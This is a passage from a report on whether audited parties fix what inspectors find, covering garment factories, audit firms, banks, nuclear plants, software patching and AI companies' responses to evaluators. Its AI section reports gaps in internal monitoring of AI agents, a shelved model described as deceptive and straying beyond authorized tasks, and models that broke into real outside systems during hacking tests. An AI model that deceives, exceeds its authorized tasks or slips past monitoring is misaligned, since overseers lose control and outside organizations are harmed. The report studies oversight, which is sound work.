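Comparing the two programs gives a rough idea of how much the arbitration clause mattered. In Boudreau's sample of Alliance suppliers, a quarter of the factories had completed at least 90 percent of their repairs when she first visited them, mostly in 2017. A little over a quarter of Accord factories had reached that level in April 2017. This is weak evidence, because her sample may not represent the whole Alliance and the two programs counted repairs separately. The Alliance may also have pushed harder because people were comparing it with the Accord. But it fits the idea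 that a shared threat to cut off orders did more for repairs than the unions' right to take buyers to arbitration.

Factory owners wanted more control. In 2019, after a long dispute, their trade association agreed to let the Accord continue for a 281-day transition period, Just Style reported. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in June 2020. Owners share control of the council with brands and unions, which may make owners more willing to cooperate but also gives the companies under inspection some say over the inspectors.

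In 2021, brands and unions signed a new binding agreement, the International Accord, and later extended the model to Pakistan. The Accord's *Status of factories in Accord programs* still lets anyone look up a factory and download its corrective action plan. Some listed factories have completed all their original repairs, while others are marked as behind schedule. Few other industries or countries have copied the model. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative to ordinary private auditing has spread on a significant scale.

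### Worker safety committees

Factory workers see hazards every day, so giving them more say might lead to more repairs. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the law.

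Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested what happened when buyers enforced it. She worked with the Alliance on an experiment at 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. She randomly chose 41 factories to start the Alliance's committee program right away, while the other 43 waited. Almost all of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper.

The program gave two days of training to two workers and two managers from each committee. Each committee then wrote an action plan, and the Alliance spent six months checking that the committee carried it out. Factories that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension. The experiment therefore tested stronger committees together with pressure from buyers, and can't show what the committees would have achieved without that pressure.

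The committees became more active. At the second visit, after three or four months of the program, 56 percent of them had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent in the other group. Factories in the program scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of safety, a small improvement. For example, workers were somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards.

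Boudreau expected stronger committees to make workers more willing to report injuries, which would make a safer factory look more dangerous, so she used several measures. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15 percent, while injuries in official registers rose slightly because of an increase in minor ones. Neither change is statistically certain, but together they are what she would expect if workers were getting hurt less and reporting more. Safety and committee activity improved most at well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

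The committees did not speed up the corrective action plans for building safety. Boudreau suggests that the remaining repairs were expensive and that a few months may not have been long enough for a committee to secure the money. A quarter of the factories also had little left to do. The experiment thus provides evidence that committees can get people to wear protective equipment such as eye guards, but not yet that they can speed up building repairs such as adding a staircase.

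It also exposed a flaw in the Alliance's monitoring. Boudreau's team found that at 13 of the 36 factories that had started the program in time, the committee had never done a risk assessment, though the Alliance had recorded that it had. In a few cases managers had done the assessment themselves, and in a couple the factory had falsified the record. Close monitoring and the threat of suspension didn't prevent these mistakes when much of the evidence arrived by email.

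A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the committees were still following the law more closely than those in the other group, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity at either stage, so the fear that stronger committees would be costly for factories seems to have been mistaken, at least over the first year.

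### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

If buyers' threats work partly because inspectors keep coming back, more frequent inspections might help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat by doubling the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. This experiment was separate from their experiment on how plants chose and paid their auditors. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than to plants it suspected.

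The plants in this group complied only slightly more than the others. The researchers think the extra inspections had little effect because they were random, and so turned up fewer of the extreme violators that the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator normally focused on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got less than one.

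An invented example shows why targeting matters. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants pollute so heavily that the regulator will act if it catches them. Twenty random inspections will find two of them on average. If experienced staff choose which 20 plants to inspect and can find six, each inspection is three times as likely to catch a heavy polluter.

Duflo and colleagues' estimate is similar. They used the experiment to model how the regulator chooses plants to inspect. In their simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, whereas the small effect of the extra inspections comes directly from the experiment. They also inferred from the model that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

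The experiment doesn't show that inspecting more often is always a waste. The Accord's engineers returned to each factory every three or four months, but they carried a list of specific repairs, and a factory that kept ignoring any of them could lose its customers. In Gujarat, by contrast, an extra visit to a moderately dirty plant usually led to nothing. Random inspections can also reveal violators the regulator never suspected, a benefit that the compliance figures don't capture.

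### Sanctions, publicity, money and worker power

The causal evidence is strongest for sanctions, because factories just above and just below Gap's pass mark were otherwise nearly the same. That evidence covers only one kind of sanction, in which the buyer threatened to end orders but also offered help and usually a second chance. Under the Accord, many buyers made a similar threat together. Its repair rates are high compared with those of ordinary social audits, but the same factories also got public plans, frequent inspections and financial help, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

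There is less evidence on whether publicity led factories to make repairs. The Accord published factories' repair plans and named the suppliers its members had cut off, so anyone could see which hazards remained. But it did this for every factory it covered, which left no unpublicized group to compare them with. Hugill and colleagues found that suppliers improve more where the press is freer, which suggests that publicity helps, though countries with a free press differ in many other ways.

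Money almost certainly matters for expensive repairs, but none of these studies isolated its effect. By November 2015, companies and factories had confirmed 1,020 finance plans to the Accord. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* reports that the Accord launched a program of direct financial support as it entered its final year, so the plans evidently weren't enough for everyone. Structural repairs lagged the most, but either a shortage of cash or slow approvals could explain that. Offering loans to a random half of the factories with overdue repairs would have helped to show how much money mattered.

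Boudreau's experiment is evidence only that worker committees backed by buyers can make a factory a little safer. Her committees could recommend repairs to management but couldn't require them. The unions in the Accord had much more power, because they helped run the program and could take a buyer to arbitration. Researchers have not tested that kind of power in an experiment, and doing so would be hard because companies rarely agree to it without a disaster like Rana Plaza.

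## How do regulated industries make firms act on findings?

A government regulator can require a firm to make repairs without its consent, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which needed brands and unions to agree before it could bind anyone. The regulator must still decide how long to give the firm, whose word to accept that the repair was made, and what to do if it wasn't. Four American systems handle these decisions differently.

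| System | Who issues the finding | Deadline | Who checks the repair | What happens if the repair isn't made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firms | The audit regulator's inspectors | 12 months | The regulator | The regulator publishes the criticism |
| Software on federal computers | The cybersecurity agency, through a public list of flaws | Three days to the next major upgrade | Federal bodies report their own progress to the agency | No penalty under the 2021 rules |
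| Banks | Bank examiners | Varies by finding | Examiners | Supervisors decide whether to go further |
| Nuclear plants | Government inspectors and the plant's own staff | "Promptly", depending on importance | The plant for minor problems, inspectors for serious ones | More inspections, and eventually a shutdown order |

### A year to fix it in private

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, and the board publishes the mistakes they find. The board also criticizes weaknesses in the firm's quality controls, but keeps those criticisms secret at first. After the 2018 inspection of Grant Thornton, it criticized how the firm supervised audits and tested clients' controls, Thomson Reuters reported.

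Under the rule set out in the PCAOB's *Remediation*, a firm has 12 months to address these criticisms to the board's satisfaction. The firm submits evidence, the staff evaluate it and the board decides. If the board isn't satisfied, it publishes the criticisms, though the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports to include such criticisms.

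If the board judges the repairs inadequate, the criticism becomes public without anyone having to argue for a punishment. Keeping the criticism secret for a year also gives the firm something to lose, which immediate publication would not.

The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that the board judges whether a firm made enough effort and progress in the 12 months after the report, so a firm could presumably satisfy the board while part of the problem remained. The public may also wait much longer than a year to see the criticisms. The board issued a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but didn't publish the report's quality control criticisms until October 2011.

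Publishing findings doesn't stop problems from coming back, either. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB had criticized Deloitte and Grant Thornton over quality control for the fourth year in a row. Grant Thornton said it was addressing the findings with new policies, training and technology. The board's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) has a section on deficiencies that recurred between 2022 and 2024.

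Inspection results for the four largest firms have since improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) discusses whether the firms got better or political pressure weakened the regulator, but describes any answer as speculative because the board's internal processes aren't public. The drop in Nike's factory grades is similarly hard to interpret, since the graders may have become stricter.

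### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors have far more power than factory auditors. They can fine a bank, restrict its growth or remove its managers. When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank replies with a plan and dates for fixing it, and examiners check the work before they close the finding. The findings, the bank's replies and the examiners' checks are all confidential.

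Silicon Valley Bank had 31 of these findings open when it failed on March 10, 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review the Federal Reserve published seven weeks later. In November 2021, examiners had criticized the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits. They criticized its board and risk management in May 2022 and its modeling of interest-rate risk in November 2022. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

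The review concluded that supervisors had missed some weaknesses and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found. Supervisory staff started drafting an enforcement agreement in 2022 and were still working on it when the bank failed. They told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The bank, meanwhile, changed the assumptions in its models so that its risks looked smaller, instead of reducing the risks themselves.

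The supervisors had the authority to act but didn't use it in time. Nothing happened automatically when a finding stayed open. Someone had to make a case for each escalation, and waiting for more evidence was usually easier.

Several of the open findings concerned the weaknesses that brought the bank down, but it would go too far to blame the failure on the open findings. The bank had put deposits that customers could withdraw at any time into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Closing a finding about computer systems wouldn't have changed that. The count was also high partly because the bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and moved into a group that gets closer supervision.

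### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at the power plants it regulates, normally at least two per site. The plant must give them free office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule, along with similar rules for banking and meat production, as a precedent for embedding evaluators at AI companies.

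US nuclear plants find most of their problems themselves. Federal rules require each plant to run a corrective action program, in which workers can report anything from a leaking valve to a missing signature. Staff sort the reports by importance, assign each one to someone and set a deadline. If the problem is significant, the plant has to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. A plant can log thousands of reports a year, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves minor ones to the plant and checks a sample. For more serious findings, NRC inspectors verify the repairs themselves.

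The NRC also publishes a chart of how it will respond to its findings. It grades each finding green, white, yellow or red, and a plant's collection of colors determines how many extra inspections it gets and how senior the officials who deal with it are. A plant in the last column is shut down. Unlike supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank, who had to make a case for tougher action, NRC officials have to make a case for leniency, because they need approval to depart from the chart.

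These arrangements didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. Staff had recorded acid deposits in the corrective action program for years while resident inspectors worked at the site, but nobody with the power to stop the reactor had grasped what the deposits meant. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined its owner $5.45 million.

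### Repair deadlines for software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers have used. In 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws, typically within two weeks. The agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the order didn't penalize those that missed the deadlines.

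In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that lets agencies put off low-risk repairs so that they can make urgent ones sooner (CISA, 2026). The deadline for each repair depends on public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and technical impact (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws and must also check whether someone has already broken in. For other flaws, they have three, 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next major upgrade (CERT/CC, *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*).

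Agencies have 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). That period ends on December 7, 2026, so nobody yet knows how well they will comply.

Three days is much faster than usual. Organizations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days to fix others, according to a Moody's report described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. They don't separate federal agencies from other organizations, so they can't show whether the deadlines work.

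CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies were fixing listed flaws nine days faster than unlisted ones on average, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. This is encouraging but weak evidence that deadlines work, because even without them agencies would probably hurry to fix flaws that attackers were using.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

A deadline for fixing a finding helps only if somebody has time to fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that by June, major organizations were disclosing about 1,300 serious flaws a month, roughly 3.5 times the previous record.

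Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and records some of the results in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, examines the ledger's November 2 version. The breakdown below comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

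| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,083 flaws they had heard about, or 4 percent. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total count of findings, including those not yet in the ledger, rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

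The real repair rate is probably higher. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and VulnCheck found 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that someone else had already found and repaired. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the ledger. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even at 12 percent, nearly 4,500 reported flaws remained unfixed.

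Most of Anthropic's findings had never reached maintainers, so they don't show that maintainers are ignoring warnings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the rest.

Maintainers have to check reports too. Anthropic now offers to send projects its findings before any human has reviewed them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because the reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Curl may not be typical, but a volunteer with a few free hours a week could easily spend them all on reports that lead to no repair. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges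 that many projects already get more reports than they can handle.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. If *a* reports arrive each month and maintainers can deal with only *c* of them, the backlog after *t* months is

(a − c) × t.

Suppose a project gets 45 reports a month and its maintainer can deal with 20. After six months, 150 reports are waiting, though nobody has refused to fix anything. A stricter deadline would have left the backlog at 150, but a second maintainer with the same amount of time would have kept it to 30.

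Organizations that pay engineers seem to keep up with fixes better than volunteers do. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These companies have more money than a volunteer, but they also have more to lose from a break-in, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are more able to fix flaws or more willing to.

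Offering help is a better way to find out why a finding hasn't been fixed. A maintainer who lacks time will usually welcome a tested patch, just as a factory owner who can't afford a staircase will welcome a loan. If the patch sits unused for months, the maintainer may doubt the finding or not care about it.

### Publishing flaws that nobody has fixed

Anthropic gives maintainers a deadline to fix the flaws it reports, then publishes them. The deadline has been 90 days, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported from January 2027. The company says secrecy protects users for less time because other people's AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

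A simple model shows how much this could matter. If others find a flaw at random, after *m* days on average, the chance that someone has found it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/m).

When rediscovery takes a year on average, the chance of it happening within 90 days is about 22 percent. If AI shortens the average to 60 days, that chance rises to 78 percent, and shortening the deadline to 30 days lowers it to 39 percent. These averages are invented, but they show why a deadline that was reasonable a few years ago might now be too long.

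The threat to publish an unfixed flaw is hard to carry out because publishing also tells attackers about it. By November 2026, Anthropic had serious reports that were past its 90-day deadline and still unpublished. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that people can't update quickly, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

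Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, as Anthropic admits. To ease the workload, it promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a pace before sending one project a large number of reports. The deadline gives maintainers who are able to fix a problem a reason to do so.

### Which features have evidence behind them

Outside inspection has the best support. Some countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, which allowed a comparison between foreign auditors that were open to inspection and those that weren't. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In banking, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared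 the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans without growing more slowly or earning less. Neither study traced individual findings, so the improvement may have come from being watched rather than from fixing particular problems.

There is some evidence that publication harms audit firms. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms. That gives firms a reason to make repairs, but it's hard to tell how many more they make as a result, since every firm faces the same 12-month rule. Gap's suppliers still provide better evidence of how a threat affects repairs than any of these four systems.

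Repair deadlines, resident inspectors and corrective action programs are mostly common practice. They may work very well, but every American nuclear plant has inspectors and a program and is subject to the NRC's escalation chart, so there is no plant without them for comparison. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a good argument for making escalation automatic, but it is only one case, and nobody knows whether an escalation chart would have saved the bank.

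Brundage and colleagues want a body modeled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Lamoreaux's results support the inspections such a body would carry out, but they don't show that it should copy the PCAOB's 12-month rule. A year is a long time to leave a problem unfixed in an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

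## Do AI companies act on what evaluators find?

For most of the serious problems that outside evaluators have found in frontier models, no company has publicly described a fix. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, searched for such fixes. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, then narrowed the list.

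| Group of findings | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response | 154 | 86% |

An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. The last condition makes the result harder to dismiss because the companies listed the hazards themselves, though one company's framework may include a hazard that another's omits.

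Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14 percent, got an adequate response. A response counted as adequate if it was a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

Governments rarely intervened. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. A company weighing the cost of a repair in those years had little reason to fear that a government would require it.

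### Fixes that companies don't announce

A company that hasn't responded publicly to a finding may still have fixed the problem. It may have removed the problem while retraining its model for other reasons. It may not want to show attackers where the vulnerability was, or its lawyers may not want it to confirm that there was one.

Let w be the share of the 25 announced responses that worked, and s the share of the other 154 findings that companies fixed without saying so. The share of significant-risk findings that companies fixed is then

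(25w + 154s) ÷ 179.

Assuming every announced response worked, the share of findings fixed depends on how many of the others companies fixed without announcing it. The total is 14 percent if they fixed none of those, 57 percent if they fixed half, and 91 percent if they fixed nine in ten. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they fixed, so the study is a much better measure of disclosure than of repair.

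For the same reason, the 14 percent is not comparable with the two-thirds of violations that Amengual and colleagues found recorded as corrected in a sportswear brand's internal files. If they had counted only repairs that the factories announced publicly, they would probably have found almost none.

The definition of a response also excludes repairs that only the evaluator describes, because it requires the company's own documentation. Companies had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Judging whether each response was proportionate also left room for opinion, and Casper has argued for deeper outside scrutiny as a co-author of the paper by Charnock and colleagues. However, he and his co-authors did set their criteria for significant risk in advance.

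Keeping a fix quiet has drawbacks even when the fix is good. Outside evaluators can't test a fix they don't know about, so they can't help close the finding. Other developers whose models have the same flaw don't learn how to remove it.

The study also covers only what outsiders found, and most of the evaluations in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* were internal.

Individual cases give some idea of how companies responded, which the totals don't show. In some, the company fixed the problem or took a burdensome precaution. In others, it disputed the finding or didn't follow its own policy. In some cases, the public can't tell what happened.

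### Repaired, or reported as repaired

In March 2026, a METR employee testing Anthropic's internal monitoring found a gap that Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, according to METR (2026). The tester also found several other new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR first wrote about the exercise. The tester suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained.

The conditions were about as favorable as they get, because the tester had access to the systems and could talk to the people who ran them, and the repair didn't require anyone to delay a product. Factories, too, do best with repairs they can make once and on their own.

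OpenAI's response to a similar exercise is harder to assess. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported in October that METR had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hadn't evaluated that claim. The Bangladesh Accord would have listed these repairs as reported but not yet verified, and nearly a quarter of the repairs in that category turned out to be missing or inadequate. The share could be different at a software company, but we have no good reason to assume it is zero.

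METR also estimated that the monitoring could cover about 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The remaining 6 to 25 percent was not eligible for monitoring. A company can fix every flaw on a list and still leave some traffic unmonitored, because extending a monitor to new systems takes more work than correcting a bug.

Holding back a finished model costs far more than either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

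This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a lot because of a finding. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself, so we can't tell from this case how it would have responded to the same results from an outsider. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so releasing a bad model could have hurt it more than usual.

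Shelving the release protected customers from the model but didn't fix it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public can't check whether the company had fixed the earlier model's problems, because people outside OpenAI can't run the same tests on an unreleased model.

The Hugging Face break-in itself also led OpenAI to act. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "temporarily slowed model development" afterward and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Like the brands that signed the Accord after Rana Plaza, OpenAI was responding to harm that had already happened. It is harder for an evaluator to persuade a company to act on a risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

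### A dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is causing the speedup, rather than, say, a larger supply of chips.

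Doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. Cotra estimates that if computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight and holds the computing power for experiments at its usual growth,

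speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labor).

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure is now closer to ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and adds that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. These are rough numbers from a very simple model, but they explain why evaluators care whether the company is at the threshold.

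Anthropic and METR described the situation differently over the following months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the wording of the two August versions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version that METR read | The best estimate is just under 2, but a higher figure is "plausible" |
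| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | The company has met the threshold |

METR thought the August report understated the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The report's "less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of two.

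METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but objected that the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In the private version, Anthropic considered its own estimate more likely to be too high than too low, which gave it a reason to stay below two.

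METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

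Anthropic declared the threshold met in its amended filing based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows this because it covers observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic could therefore reach the conclusion METR had called plausible without accepting that its August report was wrong.

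It is unclear how much METR's work influenced the change. The declaration came five days after METR published its assessment, which suggests some influence. Anthropic had already written that it might soon meet the threshold, but by then it had probably read a draft of the assessment, since it had the right to redact it. To show that evaluators matter, Anthropic could have stated which of METR's findings it accepted.

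Anthropic did not entirely hide the issue. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the company's chief executive published an essay in September urging the industry to improve AI more slowly. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review of another section of the August report, but the review came out without redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

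Declaring a threshold met is an acknowledgment of a risk. It becomes remediation only if the company then takes precautions that reduce the risk.

### When the repair is a new version of the report

METR had criticized Anthropic's account of automated research once before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

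Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) wrote a second review to cover them, expecting the company to update the public report. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the February 11 version and a revised one that it received on March 3.

Rewriting a report takes little effort, as it did for the factory that could email a missing document to its buyer, but it can still be the right fix. If an evaluator finds that a company's claim goes beyond its evidence, the company can fix the problem by weakening the claim. But if the evidence is missing because nobody ran the necessary tests, rewording the report won't provide it.

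METR also criticized the same section of the next risk report, six months later, but its complaint had changed, so this isn't quite a repeat violation. In its review of the February report, METR questioned the argument that the risk was very low. In its November review of the August report, it agreed that the risk was low but objected to how the company described the speed of its research.

### Decoupled policies and safeguards

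A company can also respond to an awkward finding by changing the policy it conflicts with. In July 2026, a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols (Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

Suppose a company promises to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 20 on a test of hacking skill, and an evaluator measures a score of 25. The company can add the safeguards, hold the model back or raise the limit to 30. Raising the limit is the easiest option, and it means the score no longer counts as a violation even though the model hasn't changed. Factories rarely have this option, because the buyer writes the code of conduct and sets the pass mark.

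Some revisions are reasonable. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience, and a test that every new model passes easily now gives them little information. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. A company's reasons for changing a limit are easier to believe if it makes the change before it has the results.

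Public ratings don't put much pressure on companies to fix what evaluators find either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and surveys them about outside testing before release. None of the six areas focuses on whether a company fixed the problems found in earlier evaluations, so a company could in principle earn a decent grade with many findings still unfixed.

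Sometimes a company's practice falls short of its policy even though the policy hasn't changed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content. Because of the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier estimate of some chemical and biological risks, though it still rated them as low.

This looks like the unplanned kind of decoupling that Crilly and colleagues found in multinational companies. The safeguard existed, and people at Anthropic presumably believed it worked everywhere it was supposed to. The company deserves credit for disclosing the gap. But a risk assessment that relies on a safeguard is reliable only if recent checks show that the safeguard is running.

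### The same failure in test after test

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into the real computer systems of outside organizations while Anthropic or its partners were testing their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

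Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. They found a fourth incident in them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

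That search was thorough, though it relied partly on a Claude model to judge the behavior of other Claude models. It also illustrates how an outside evaluator can help without finding anything itself. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing files for METR, and might otherwise have missed it.

The failure recurred, but it wasn't a repeat violation, because nobody had reported the January incident when the later ones took place. The problem hadn't been detected, so nobody had a finding to act on. A stricter repair deadline therefore wouldn't have prevented the later incidents, but checking in January whether the test environment was really offline probably would have.

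Other developers have had similar failures. Charnock and colleagues cite a news report from August 2026 that one of Meta's models got online through a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems. Factory auditors see the same pattern when one supplier unlocks its fire exits after an audit but an unaudited supplier next door keeps its exits locked. A published finding helps other companies only if someone there reads it and checks for the same mistake.

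### Four chatbots tested in secret

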